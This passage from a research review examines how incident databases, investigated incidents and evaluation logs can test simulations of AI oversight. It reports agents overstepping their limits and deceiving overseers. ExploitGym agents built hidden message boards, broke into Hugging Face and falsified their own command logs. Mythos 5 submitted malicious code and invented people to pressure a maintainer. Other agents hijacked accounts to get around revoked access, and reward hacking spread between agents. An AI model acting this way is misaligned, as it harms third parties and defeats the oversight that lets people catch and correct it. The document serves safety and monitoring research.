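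The finding that attracted the most attention was a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two other series to check whether people were just talking more about AI. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore almost tripled relative to general discussion of scheming.

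The comparison makes it unlikely that increased discussion of AI explains the whole rise. It does not distinguish a higher rate of misbehaviour from wider use of agents, because someone who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent creates new opportunities for misbehaviour without necessarily posting more about AI. OpenClaw and several more agentic models came out during the study period. People may also have become more likely to post screenshots after seeing stories like Yue's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and say their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

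The 4.9-fold rise is the product of changes in agent use, in the chance that an event leads to a post the method counts, and in the true rate of events per task. The splits below are invented, and each multiplies to about 4.9.

| Use of agents | Chance of a counted post | True rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| × 2.0 | × 1.0 | × 2.45 |
| × 2.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| × 3.5 | × 1.7 | × 0.82 |

In the last row, agents became better behaved while the count rose almost fivefold. The study is therefore compatible with a simulation that predicts a constant rate of incidents per task, and also with one that predicts a doubling of that rate. Figures on agent use would narrow the possibilities. If use had only doubled, the rate could not have stayed constant unless the chance of an incident leading to a counted post rose 2.45-fold in four months. Anyone defending the constant-rate simulation would have to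 explain that rise.

The study also probably over-represents coding agents, because X attracts many technology professionals. Employees often cannot post their company's transcripts, and some screenshots may be fake. The data cannot be used to estimate a rate, because the study has no count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. That is plausible for the number of events, since most users never post.

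### METR's catalogue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a much smaller collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with more detail on severity. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

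These numbers reflect what METR found interesting and what companies published. METR's evaluations produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose the 18 after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. That difference reflects how much the two companies published, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

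The severity grading is more useful for testing simulations of oversight. METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task, the middle tiers cover getting around routine security or monitoring, and the top tier covers resisting an active investigation or shutdown. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier. A simulation with several layers of oversight could sort its events in the same way, which would make the comparison more direct than one based on the amount of harm.

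In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This conclusion holds for the 44 incidents but should not be extended to agents in general, because an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The catalogue therefore cannot be used to distinguish a simulation in which 2% of out-of-scope actions leave no trace from one in which every such action leaves a trace.

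### What overlap between databases can estimate

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If 20% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 20% of all the fish. This is capture-recapture. With two incident databases, an event in both plays the part of a marked fish that turns up again. If the databases have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries, and *m* events appear in both, the estimated total is

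*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The formula assumes that an event in one database is no more likely than any other event to be in the second. This assumption fails when the databases share news sources. Suppose that oversight fails 1,000 times and newspapers report 100 of the failures. If two databases draw only on newspapers and independently record 60 and 40 of those 100 failures, about 24 will appear in both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of failures that newspapers reported and omits the other 900.

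Real databases share sources in this way. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an event that is also number 1469 in the AI Incident Database, and both databases rely heavily on press reports. MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so applying the formula to these two would return the AI Incident Database's own total. Kumar and colleagues found many events through more than one channel, but they state that such duplicates cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed or found.

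Posts on X do not seem to be a better second source, even though users can publish them without a journalist. At least four of the seven agentic incidents in Atherton's February to April batch also appear in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Taken at face value, this means that the study included at least 57% of all incidents and that the total was at most about 1,200 (7 × 698 / 4). But it is hard to believe that most agent incidents end up as screenshots on X. More likely, the same few events spread widely and were easy to find for both collections. Three of the four attracted between six and eight posts each, while the average incident had 1.3. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

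With three or more databases, statisticians can allow for some of this dependence, but they still can't use the overlap to estimate how many events had no chance of entering any of them. A company could get a better estimate from two sources that miss events for different reasons, such as customer complaints and a random sample of its own transcripts.

### Predictions that counts can test

Because exposure and recall are unknown, a database count cannot test a predicted rate, and it can test a trend only if the predicted change is larger than any believable change in use and reporting. It can show that a simulation predicts too few incidents. The study of X found 182 incidents with a score of 6 or more. If a simulation, scaled up to worldwide use, implied only a few dozen such incidents in those five months, the count would be evidence against the simulation even if half of the 182 were mistakes.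 The researcher would first have to remove cases that the simulation does not cover, such as an agent that lied about its work without doing anything out of scope. The count cannot show that a simulation predicts too many incidents, because low recall could always explain the difference, even if the simulation implied a million.

An ordering predicted by a simulation can match an incident database simply because of how the incidents became public. For example, a simulation might predict that more autonomous agents do more harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, among records in which a generative system's agent acted, the share with realized harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. But most of the records about assistants are vulnerabilities that researchers reported before anyone came to harm, while many of those about autonomous systems are accidents. Among accidents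 with no adversary, harm occurred in 16 of 17 records for semi-autonomous systems and 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares with harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% from the least to the most autonomous. Some of these figures rest on only one or two records, so they don't refute the prediction either. A researcher testing an ordering should compare events that became public by the same route and check that enough records remain.

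Databases are best at contradicting claims that something cannot happen. Many simulations treat permissions as fixed limits, so that an agent without access to a system cannot act on it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that an agent lost its access to the messaging service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another report, a Gemini agent that was allowed only to plan started a second agent with permission to write files. One genuine case is enough to show that the simulation leaves out a route around the controls, so neither exposure nor recall matters here. The test does depend on the case being genuine, which a screenshot alone can rarely establish.

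## Using investigated incidents: testing a mechanism on a single case

Even a genuine screenshot almost never shows why an agent acted. Investigators who have the agent's full transcript can put events in order, read the reasons the agent wrote as it worked, and find out who noticed the problem and when. This detail lets a researcher test a simulation's mechanism (the chain of causes it assumes) against a single case.

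### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, and later published a technical report on what happened instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account based on six days at the company and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

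Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages in the repository and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
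| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the repository | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a message board and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the repository | After another alert, staff found the break-in and replaced the repository |
| 7–8 July | Built new message boards | OpenAI had allowed testing to resume |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
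| 16–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI received a new alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |

A monitor raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and the staff who investigated it judged that the evaluation could continue. The invented example with 6,590 alerts a month cannot reproduce this error, because its reviewers recognise every real event they read about. In early July, staff closed the hole the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Within a day of restarting, agents had built another message board. To represent this case, a simulation must include some probability that staff misjudge an alert and some probability that they fix a flaw without stopping the behaviour behind it. The case shows that both can happen,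 but a single case is not enough to estimate how often they do.

Wijk and colleagues also used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents stated in their transcripts for joining the attack. These agents all joined in the hour when the most agents did, and each could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. This gives some support to Graber's model of the attackers as a crowd. But 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator, and nobody has compared how soon agents with and without such assignments attacked.

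Some simulations rely on agents to report one another. If even 1% of agents did so, about 13 of these 1,300 transcripts should contain a report to a human. Wijk and colleagues found no reports, and only three to six agents that considered making one. Some of those agents saw no way to reach anyone, so the result might differ in a system with an obvious reporting channel.

These transcripts are imperfect evidence. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands, although every case the investigators found was a small test. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out deception.

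### The AI Security Institute's incident and its replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. It gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

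In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The evaluation itself had no monitor, but AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

The ten runs with unsanctioned actions are not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went out of scope, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

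Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. A modeller might conclude that the agent attacked because it wrongly believed this, and that better information would have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the case. They summarised the transcript up to the point where the agent was about to submit its code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated responses.

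With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. For this case, a simulation would therefore be wrong to lower the attempt rate when the model has better information about the target, but roughly right to lower it when the model is explicitly told not to attack.

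The replays also show that an agent's stated reasons may reveal little. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that looks for such reasoning would have found nothing in the other runs.

A model may behave differently if it suspects that a replay is a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues left out the results for GPT-6 Astra for that reason. They also started their replays just before the attack, so their results cannot show how often an agent gets that far.

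In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of 18 AI incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it did. They ask whether the record fits the pattern an explanation describes, whether the explanation accounts for the events at least as well as its rivals, and whether any evidence distinguishes it from them. Transcripts alone seldom meet the last standard, but a replay can, because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Wijk and colleagues could not replay the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI had deactivated the research model responsible for most of it.

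### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

Without a replay, a researcher can still look for comparisons within the incident. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Bouke uses these figures to compare never-solved tasks with solved ones. If agents discussed *D* tasks in all, the share of never-solved tasks they discussed is 0.93*D*/198, and the share of solved tasks is 0.07*D*/700. Dividing one by the other removes *D*:

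(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

If *D* were 200, for example, agents would have discussed 186 of the 198 never-solved tasks (94%) and 14 of the 700 others (2%). Out-of-scope coordination was therefore about 47 times as common for never-solved tasks as for the others. Rounding in the 93% figure alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

The calculation assumes that both published percentages refer to the same 898 tasks, and it counts a task as impossible if no model has solved it. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, well above the 22% that no model has solved. Some of the solved tasks may therefore have been impossible by the intended route and solved through a shortcut.

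A bigger problem is that agents with impossible tasks may have far more time to find a message board, because they can continue for days while an agent that solves its task stops. If agents spent ten times as long on each never-solved task, the ratio per hour of work would be about 5. OpenAI's data suggest that time matters. Bouke reads from OpenAI's chart that participation in the message board was close to zero at the three lowest of seven reasoning-effort settings and about 7% at the highest.

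The ratio can still test whether a simulation correctly predicts which tasks lead to more out-of-scope coordination. If a simulation gives agents the same hourly chance of such coordination whether or not their task is possible, it could match this record only if agents had spent about 47 times as long on each never-solved task as on each of the others. OpenAI could check this from its logs.

### Did the behaviour spread by contact?

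Epidemic models of AI misbehaviour assume that it spreads from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this assumption in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Over five rounds, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network.

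The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In related experiments, Vaid controlled exactly what each agent saw, which gives firmer evidence that seeing cheating causes agents to cheat. When the shared record contained one cheat labelled as accepted, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, so a contact rate measured on one model may be useless for another.

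Vaid also found that cheating can rise without any contact with a cheater. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not see the sentence. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated in 14% of cases, compared with none when the record was empty. A cluster of misbehaving agents may therefore share only their instructions or a frustrating task.

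Incident transcripts support spread by contact only if they show that agents read about the behaviour before taking it up. The Hugging Face transcripts largely show this. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed when each agent found the message board and when it joined the attack. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, and agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

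The same order of events would appear if agents were responding to a new opportunity. They had been able to read about efforts to get into Hugging Face since the day before, but the surge came only after one agent posted a working method. Agents may already have been willing to attack, and only the means spread. In Bouke's terms, a shared method raises the environment yield, while a shared sense of permission raises the attempt rate. Failed attempts from before the method was posted would help distinguish the two explanations, since many of them would suggest that agents were already willing.

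The transcripts would also have to include agents that never saw the message board, the equivalent of Vaid's 2%. Wijk and colleagues' main set of transcripts leaves them out because OpenAI selected it by searching for agents that had used the board. Adding a random sample of the other agents would not be enough, because the agents that found the board were more likely to have impossible tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the board has no effect, and that 50% of agents with never-solved tasks attack, compared with 1% of the others. If 90% of readers and 20% of non-readers have never-solved tasks, 45% of readers and 11% of non-readers will attack, a difference that could be mistaken for contagion even though it comes entirely from the tasks.

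OpenAI gave some tasks to several agents, which allows a fairer comparison. The researcher could pair agents with the same model, task and budget, where only one had found the board by a given hour. If both were equally likely to try to get into Hugging Face over the next few hours, that would contradict spread by contact.

Copying should also leave traces in the content, whereas independently invented versions should differ and not refer to one another. The Hugging Face agents both copied and invented independently. Two of them set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently independently, and a later agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the idea. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the record of their commands before another agent published an easy method. By the end of that day, at least 30 had done it. A simulation in which every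 case descends from one original would not fit this record.

OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, erasing every message in it, which provides a further test of whether the behaviour spread only by contact. If it did, it should not have returned until somebody reintroduced it. Agents had built a new message board by 8 July, and a few hours later another agent, unaware of that board, started the one that 1,200 agents would use. OpenAI says that the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and that training had rewarded improvised communication. Contact therefore explains the attack's scale better than its origin. A simulation needs both the rate at which agents start such behaviour unprompted and the rate at which they copy it. Vaid's networks cannot supply the unprompted rate because Vaid planted the first cheat.

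Restraint can also spread between agents. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in Vaid's networks at 12%, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. On OpenAI's message board, one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan after another objected that this would be social engineering. Few agents seem to have held back for such reasons, but a model in which only bad behaviour spreads would omit this effect.

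### What 22 incident reports have in common

Bouke audited public reports of 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026, including the two above. In 20 of them, the agent had an effect outside its allowed scope, and the other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test environment. According to the published accounts, the agent continued in 13 incidents when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five accounts do not mention stopping. For nine incidents, it is unknown whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. This count is uncertain because two independent readings of the reports agreed only 55% of the time on whether this was possible.

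The 20 out of 22 cannot be used as an environment yield. Developers and evaluators usually write a report because an action took effect, and they do not say how many attempts the environment blocked. The same 20 reports of actions that took effect could come from 25 attempts, a yield of 80%, or from 1,000 attempts, a yield of 2%.

The 13 agents that continued are a selected group for the same reason, since nobody has a reason to report an agent that stops before it does anything wrong. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it identified the target as real, but these cases were recorded only because it had already broken in.

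Selection also affects what the reports can show about impossible tasks. Bouke classes the task as impossible within the rules in six incidents and feasible in three. This would be evidence that impossible tasks are dangerous only if they made up less than two thirds of all the tasks agents attempted, and the reports do not give that share. ExploitGym is an exception, since OpenAI published the number of never-solved tasks, including those nobody discussed on the board.

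Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, occurred in deployment. The rest occurred in evaluations, internal tests or training, often with safeguards switched off. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. An attempt rate from the original tests could therefore be a hundred times too high for a deployed agent. But the single deployment case does not show that deployed agents rarely fail, because developers can search their own test transcripts after an incident, while many logs of deployed agents stay with the customers who run them.

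## Using evaluation logs: from a score to a rate per attempt

Test transcripts are useful even when no incident follows, because they include the runs in which an agent behaved well or gave up. But a simulation usually needs the probability of an event at each step, while evaluators usually publish one score per model. To convert the score to that probability, a researcher has to know what the evaluators counted and how many chances each agent had.

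### Capability and propensity

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking out of the isolated environment it runs in. A propensity evaluation measures whether it tends to do so. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. Models with the same capability can differ in propensity. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulated test of criminal behaviour, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their actions almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity to cause excessive harm.

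Capability results mostly supply a simulation's inputs. For example, Ozer and colleagues chose an average agent capability of 0.63 by judgment, and a test of escape skills could replace that guess. That test could not confirm their simulated incident rate, because evaluators normally instruct the agent to escape, whereas the simulation has to predict how often an agent would try unprompted. Only a propensity evaluation measures something like the simulation's output. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents stand-in tools that imitate a dangerous capability, so that evaluators do not mistake a lack of skill for restraint.

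An agent's propensity changes with the conditions it works in, so Reid and colleagues expect evaluators to rely on capability instead when they cannot foresee those conditions. A modeller who does the same must assume that agents attempt everything they can do, which gives a worst case rather than an estimate of what usually happens.

Even a propensity score may not be a rate. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models' behaviour under pressure in 904 scenarios, with a judge model scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.66 and scored at least 4 in 90% of scenarios. The remaining 10% includes borderline answers, and the scenarios are not a sample of ordinary work, so 10% is not the model's chance of misbehaving on a task. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge's scores but seldom with its list of failures, and a simulation of specific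 events would need that list.

Two evaluations that both report "violations" may also count different things. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports the experiment behind Bouke's earlier example, in which 82% of runs contained a prohibited attempt and 41% a successful one. Bouke cites another evaluation in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). The model in this other evaluation looks worse if evaluators count attempts, but much safer if they count successes. Neither count means much in a chat without tools. The two models that Yu and colleagues tested complied perfectly there, but broke the same rules at rates of up to 85% once they had tools.

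### Equal scores from unequal agents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each get ten attempts at a task that is impossible within the rules. The first has a 2% chance per attempt of taking an out-of-scope action that succeeds, and it never gives up. The second has a 5% chance, but also a 20% chance per attempt of stopping to ask for help. After ten attempts, 18% of the first agent's runs and 19% of the second's have ended in an out-of-scope action, so an evaluator would report nearly the same score for both.

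With 50 attempts, the figures are 64% and 20%. The second agent is more dangerous on any single attempt but much safer on a long task, because most of its runs end in a request for help. The scores at ten attempts don't show either difference. Dividing them by ten gives 1.8% and 1.9%, which are not the actual rates per attempt.

### The competing-hazards model

Bouke describes a run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of *K*. An attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

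- completion, in which the agent finishes the task within its permissions;
- a safe stop, in which it declares the task impossible or hands it to a person, and does nothing more;
- escape, in which an out-of-scope action takes effect.

Otherwise the run continues. It also continues after an out-of-scope attempt that the environment blocks, and the agent may then try something else.

Each ending has a hazard, which is the probability that a run ends that way at a given attempt if the run reaches that attempt. The hazards are *s* for completion, *g* for a safe stop and *e* for escape. The escape hazard is the attempt rate times the environment yield, *e* = *a* × *b*. A monitor adds a fourth hazard, *d*, only if it halts runs, because otherwise it does not change when a run ends. The total, *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*, is the probability that the run ends at that attempt.

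To escape on the third attempt, an agent must first get through two attempts without the run ending. The probability of escape within *K* attempts is therefore

*F*(*K*) = *e*₁ + (1 − *h*₁)*e*₂ + (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)*e*₃ + … ,

with one term for each attempt. If the hazards stay constant, the sum simplifies to

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

The fraction *e*/*h* is the share of all endings that are escapes, and the term in brackets is the probability that the run has ended by attempt *K*. In Bouke's example, escape and completion are equally likely and nothing else can end the run. If each has a hazard of 1%, then *h* is 2%, and the probability of escape within ten attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 9.1% (Bouke's paper gives 9.2%). If each has a hazard of 10%, the probability is 44.6%. The table also includes the two invented agents.

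| Escape, completion and safe stop per attempt | Escaped within 10 attempts | Within 50 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 0% | 9.1% | 32% | 50% |
| 10%, 10%, 0% | 44.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 2%, 0%, 0% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| 5%, 0%, 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |

The first two agents have the same ratio of escape to completion, so with no limit on attempts they would escape equally often. They differ at ten attempts only because the second agent's runs end sooner. The agent in the third row can neither complete the task nor stop, so it is certain to escape eventually. OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up on the never-solved ExploitGym tasks, so those tasks came close to this case.

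Simulations of oversight usually contain many agents, and one escape may be enough to do harm. If ten agents each have a 9.1% chance of escaping and act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.909¹⁰, or about 61%. If they share a weakness, such as the same misconfigured network, it could be anywhere from 9.1% to 91%. Bouke suggests using the independent figure as a baseline for agents that can share what they find. If these agents escape more often than the baseline in the same total number of attempts, sharing has increased escapes, provided the experimenters have ruled out a common weakness.

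### Runs that reach the end of their budget

A run that uses up its last attempt has not completed, stopped or escaped. Statisticians call such a run censored, because the log shows that nothing had ended it by attempt *K* but not what would have happened at attempt *K* + 1. Evaluators who record censored runs as "failed" mix agents that would have kept trying with agents that had safely stopped. For example, 82% of runs by the agent that scored 18% were still going when the budget ran out, compared with 6% for the agent that scored 19%. If the censored runs were recorded as failures, these two agents would look alike in every column of the log.

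The Aalen–Johansen estimator, a standard method for this kind of data, includes each censored run up to the point where it was cut off. At each attempt, it divides the number of escapes by the number of runs still going, multiplies the result by the estimated share of runs that reach that attempt, and adds the product to a running total. In an invented example with attempts grouped in fives, evaluators start 200 runs, half with a budget of five attempts and half with a budget of ten. During the first five attempts, 20 runs escape, 60 complete or stop, and 120 are still going. Half of those 120 have used up their budget, so 60 continue, and 12 of them escape during the next five attempts.

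Escapes make up 32 of the 200 runs, or 16%, but this calculation counts the 60 censored runs as safe for all ten attempts. The estimator assumes they would have escaped at the same rate as the 60 that continued. It adds 10% for the first five attempts to 60% × 20% for the rest, which gives 22%. When every run has the same budget, the estimate at that budget equals the share of runs that escaped, and the method adds only the estimates for fewer attempts.

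The calculation is valid only if the evaluators fixed the budgets in advance. If they stopped runs early because an agent began to look dangerous, the runs that continued would be safer than the ones they stopped. The estimate may also not hold for other budgets. An agent that knows it has two tries left may behave differently from one that knows it has 40, so its hazards can depend on the budget. Bouke proposes testing this by estimating the hazards at some budgets and predicting the escape rate at others, once with the budget hidden from the agent and once with it disclosed. Researchers could apply the same held-out test to a simulation of agents that retry.

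### What 102 evaluations record

Bouke checked 102 multi-step evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026, for the information the model needs. Of these, 87 record out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification. Only 26 treat a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 20 do both.

Seventy-nine evaluations either group running out of budget with failure or do not mention the distinction in their published material. Only 23 distinguish blocked attempts from effective ones, 12 of them partially. The evaluations count attempts in 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute of running time, and 90 do not report whether the agent knows its budget. None records everything needed to estimate the full model. The closest is a study of reasoning effort that released 840 runs and logged both blocked and effective calls, but did not code safe stops.

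These counts are approximate. A second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first reading on the unit of attempt only half the time. But even with every unclear answer resolved in the evaluators' favour, no evaluation with step-by-step logs met all the conditions.

The reasoning-effort study also shows why the environment yield matters. It found no unauthorised tool calls at either low or maximum effort, whereas OpenAI's agents used their message board more at higher effort. Bouke points out that the results are compatible. In the study, the software blocked the prohibited tools, so no attempt could become a violation and the yield was zero.

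At least one later evaluation, *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), counts each type of ending separately. In one of its comparisons, with 420 runs in each condition, out-of-bounds endings rose from 5 to 104 and refusals rose from 18 to 210. A score based only on out-of-bounds endings would have shown that the model had become more dangerous, but not that half of its runs now ended in refusal.

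A researcher can still test a simulation against a bare score without converting the score into a rate. They can run the simulation with the evaluation's budget, unit of attempt and opportunities for misbehaviour, then compare the share of runs that end in escape with the score. A clear mismatch counts against the simulation, but many combinations of hazards could produce a match, as the two invented agents show.

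### What designed experiments can test

Experimenters who control the environment can set the yield and change one condition at a time. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Missing Boundary* for a failure that could affect any long task. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces it with a summary, which may keep the goal but omit the prohibitions. For example, the summary for an agent restoring a broken service might include which earlier version to return to but omit the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

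Ying and colleagues gave five models legitimate tasks in six fields and always left them a permitted way to finish. They varied whether the agent could still see its rules and whether the environment offered an unsafe action that would work. Each cell of the table gives the share of 300 runs in which the agent did something unauthorised that took effect.

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
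|---|---|---|
| Rules still visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

The two yields were zero because no unsafe action was available, so they aren't evidence that agents without their rules are otherwise safe. When the unsafe action was available, it always worked, so the difference between 9.33% and 55% reflects a change in the attempt rate. A simulation would fail this test if it gave an agent the same attempt rate throughout a long task regardless of what the agent's summary left out.

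In ten further fields, the rate was 62% with the rules missing and 0% when the experimenters restored them and changed nothing else. In a third comparison, the rate was 0% when summaries kept the rules and 87% when they omitted them. The 87% is high partly because it comes from the four fields with the highest rates in the earlier experiment. Pressure to finish mattered less than the missing rules. In the riskiest condition, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models did slightly better under it.

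These percentages come from a test of a mechanism, and a simulation should not use them as parameters. The rate ranged from 20% to 100% across the ten further fields and from 30% to 92% across models. The experimenters also removed the rules on purpose, so a simulation needs a separate figure for how often real summaries omit them. If 1% of long tasks lost a rule, a tenth of those offered an unsafe action, and the model took it 55% of the time, there would be 55 failures per 100,000 long tasks.

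Safe stopping can be tested in the same way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass is cheating. When agents could flag the task for a human, which ended the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A simulation without a safe stop would therefore overestimate cheating for some models, and one that gave every model the same tendency to stop would be wrong about others.

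Zhong and colleagues did not report how many runs ended with a flag, so, as Bouke notes, it is unclear whether runs simply ended before the agent could cheat or whether the new option also made agents less inclined to cheat. Their results on repeated submissions offer a clue. Averaged over all models, allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. If each submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten would have produced a rate of 98%. Agents that cheat at all seem mostly to do so by their first submission. If GPT-5 follows this pattern, ending its runs after a failed submission would have prevented little cheating, so the option to ask for help probably changed what it did before submitting anything. The same figures show that multiplying a one-try rate by the number of tries can greatly overstate how often agents cheat.

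Small differences in the set-up also produced large differences in the score. On one set of tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. With a single altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from large software projects and on 2.9% of short programming problems. When the cheating is known, a monitor's recall can also be measured directly. Monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems and 42–65% on the large projects. A simulation that used the short-problem figure for agents working on large projects would overstate how much its monitors catch. The tested models date from 2025, so current models would need new measurements.

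### From the test to deployment

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it and the context of use. Suppose two clinics use the same model, but one clinic's software makes it ask about a patient's medications before it answers. A test of the model alone could not distinguish the two systems. A rate from an evaluation therefore applies to deployment only to the extent that the model, software and context all match.

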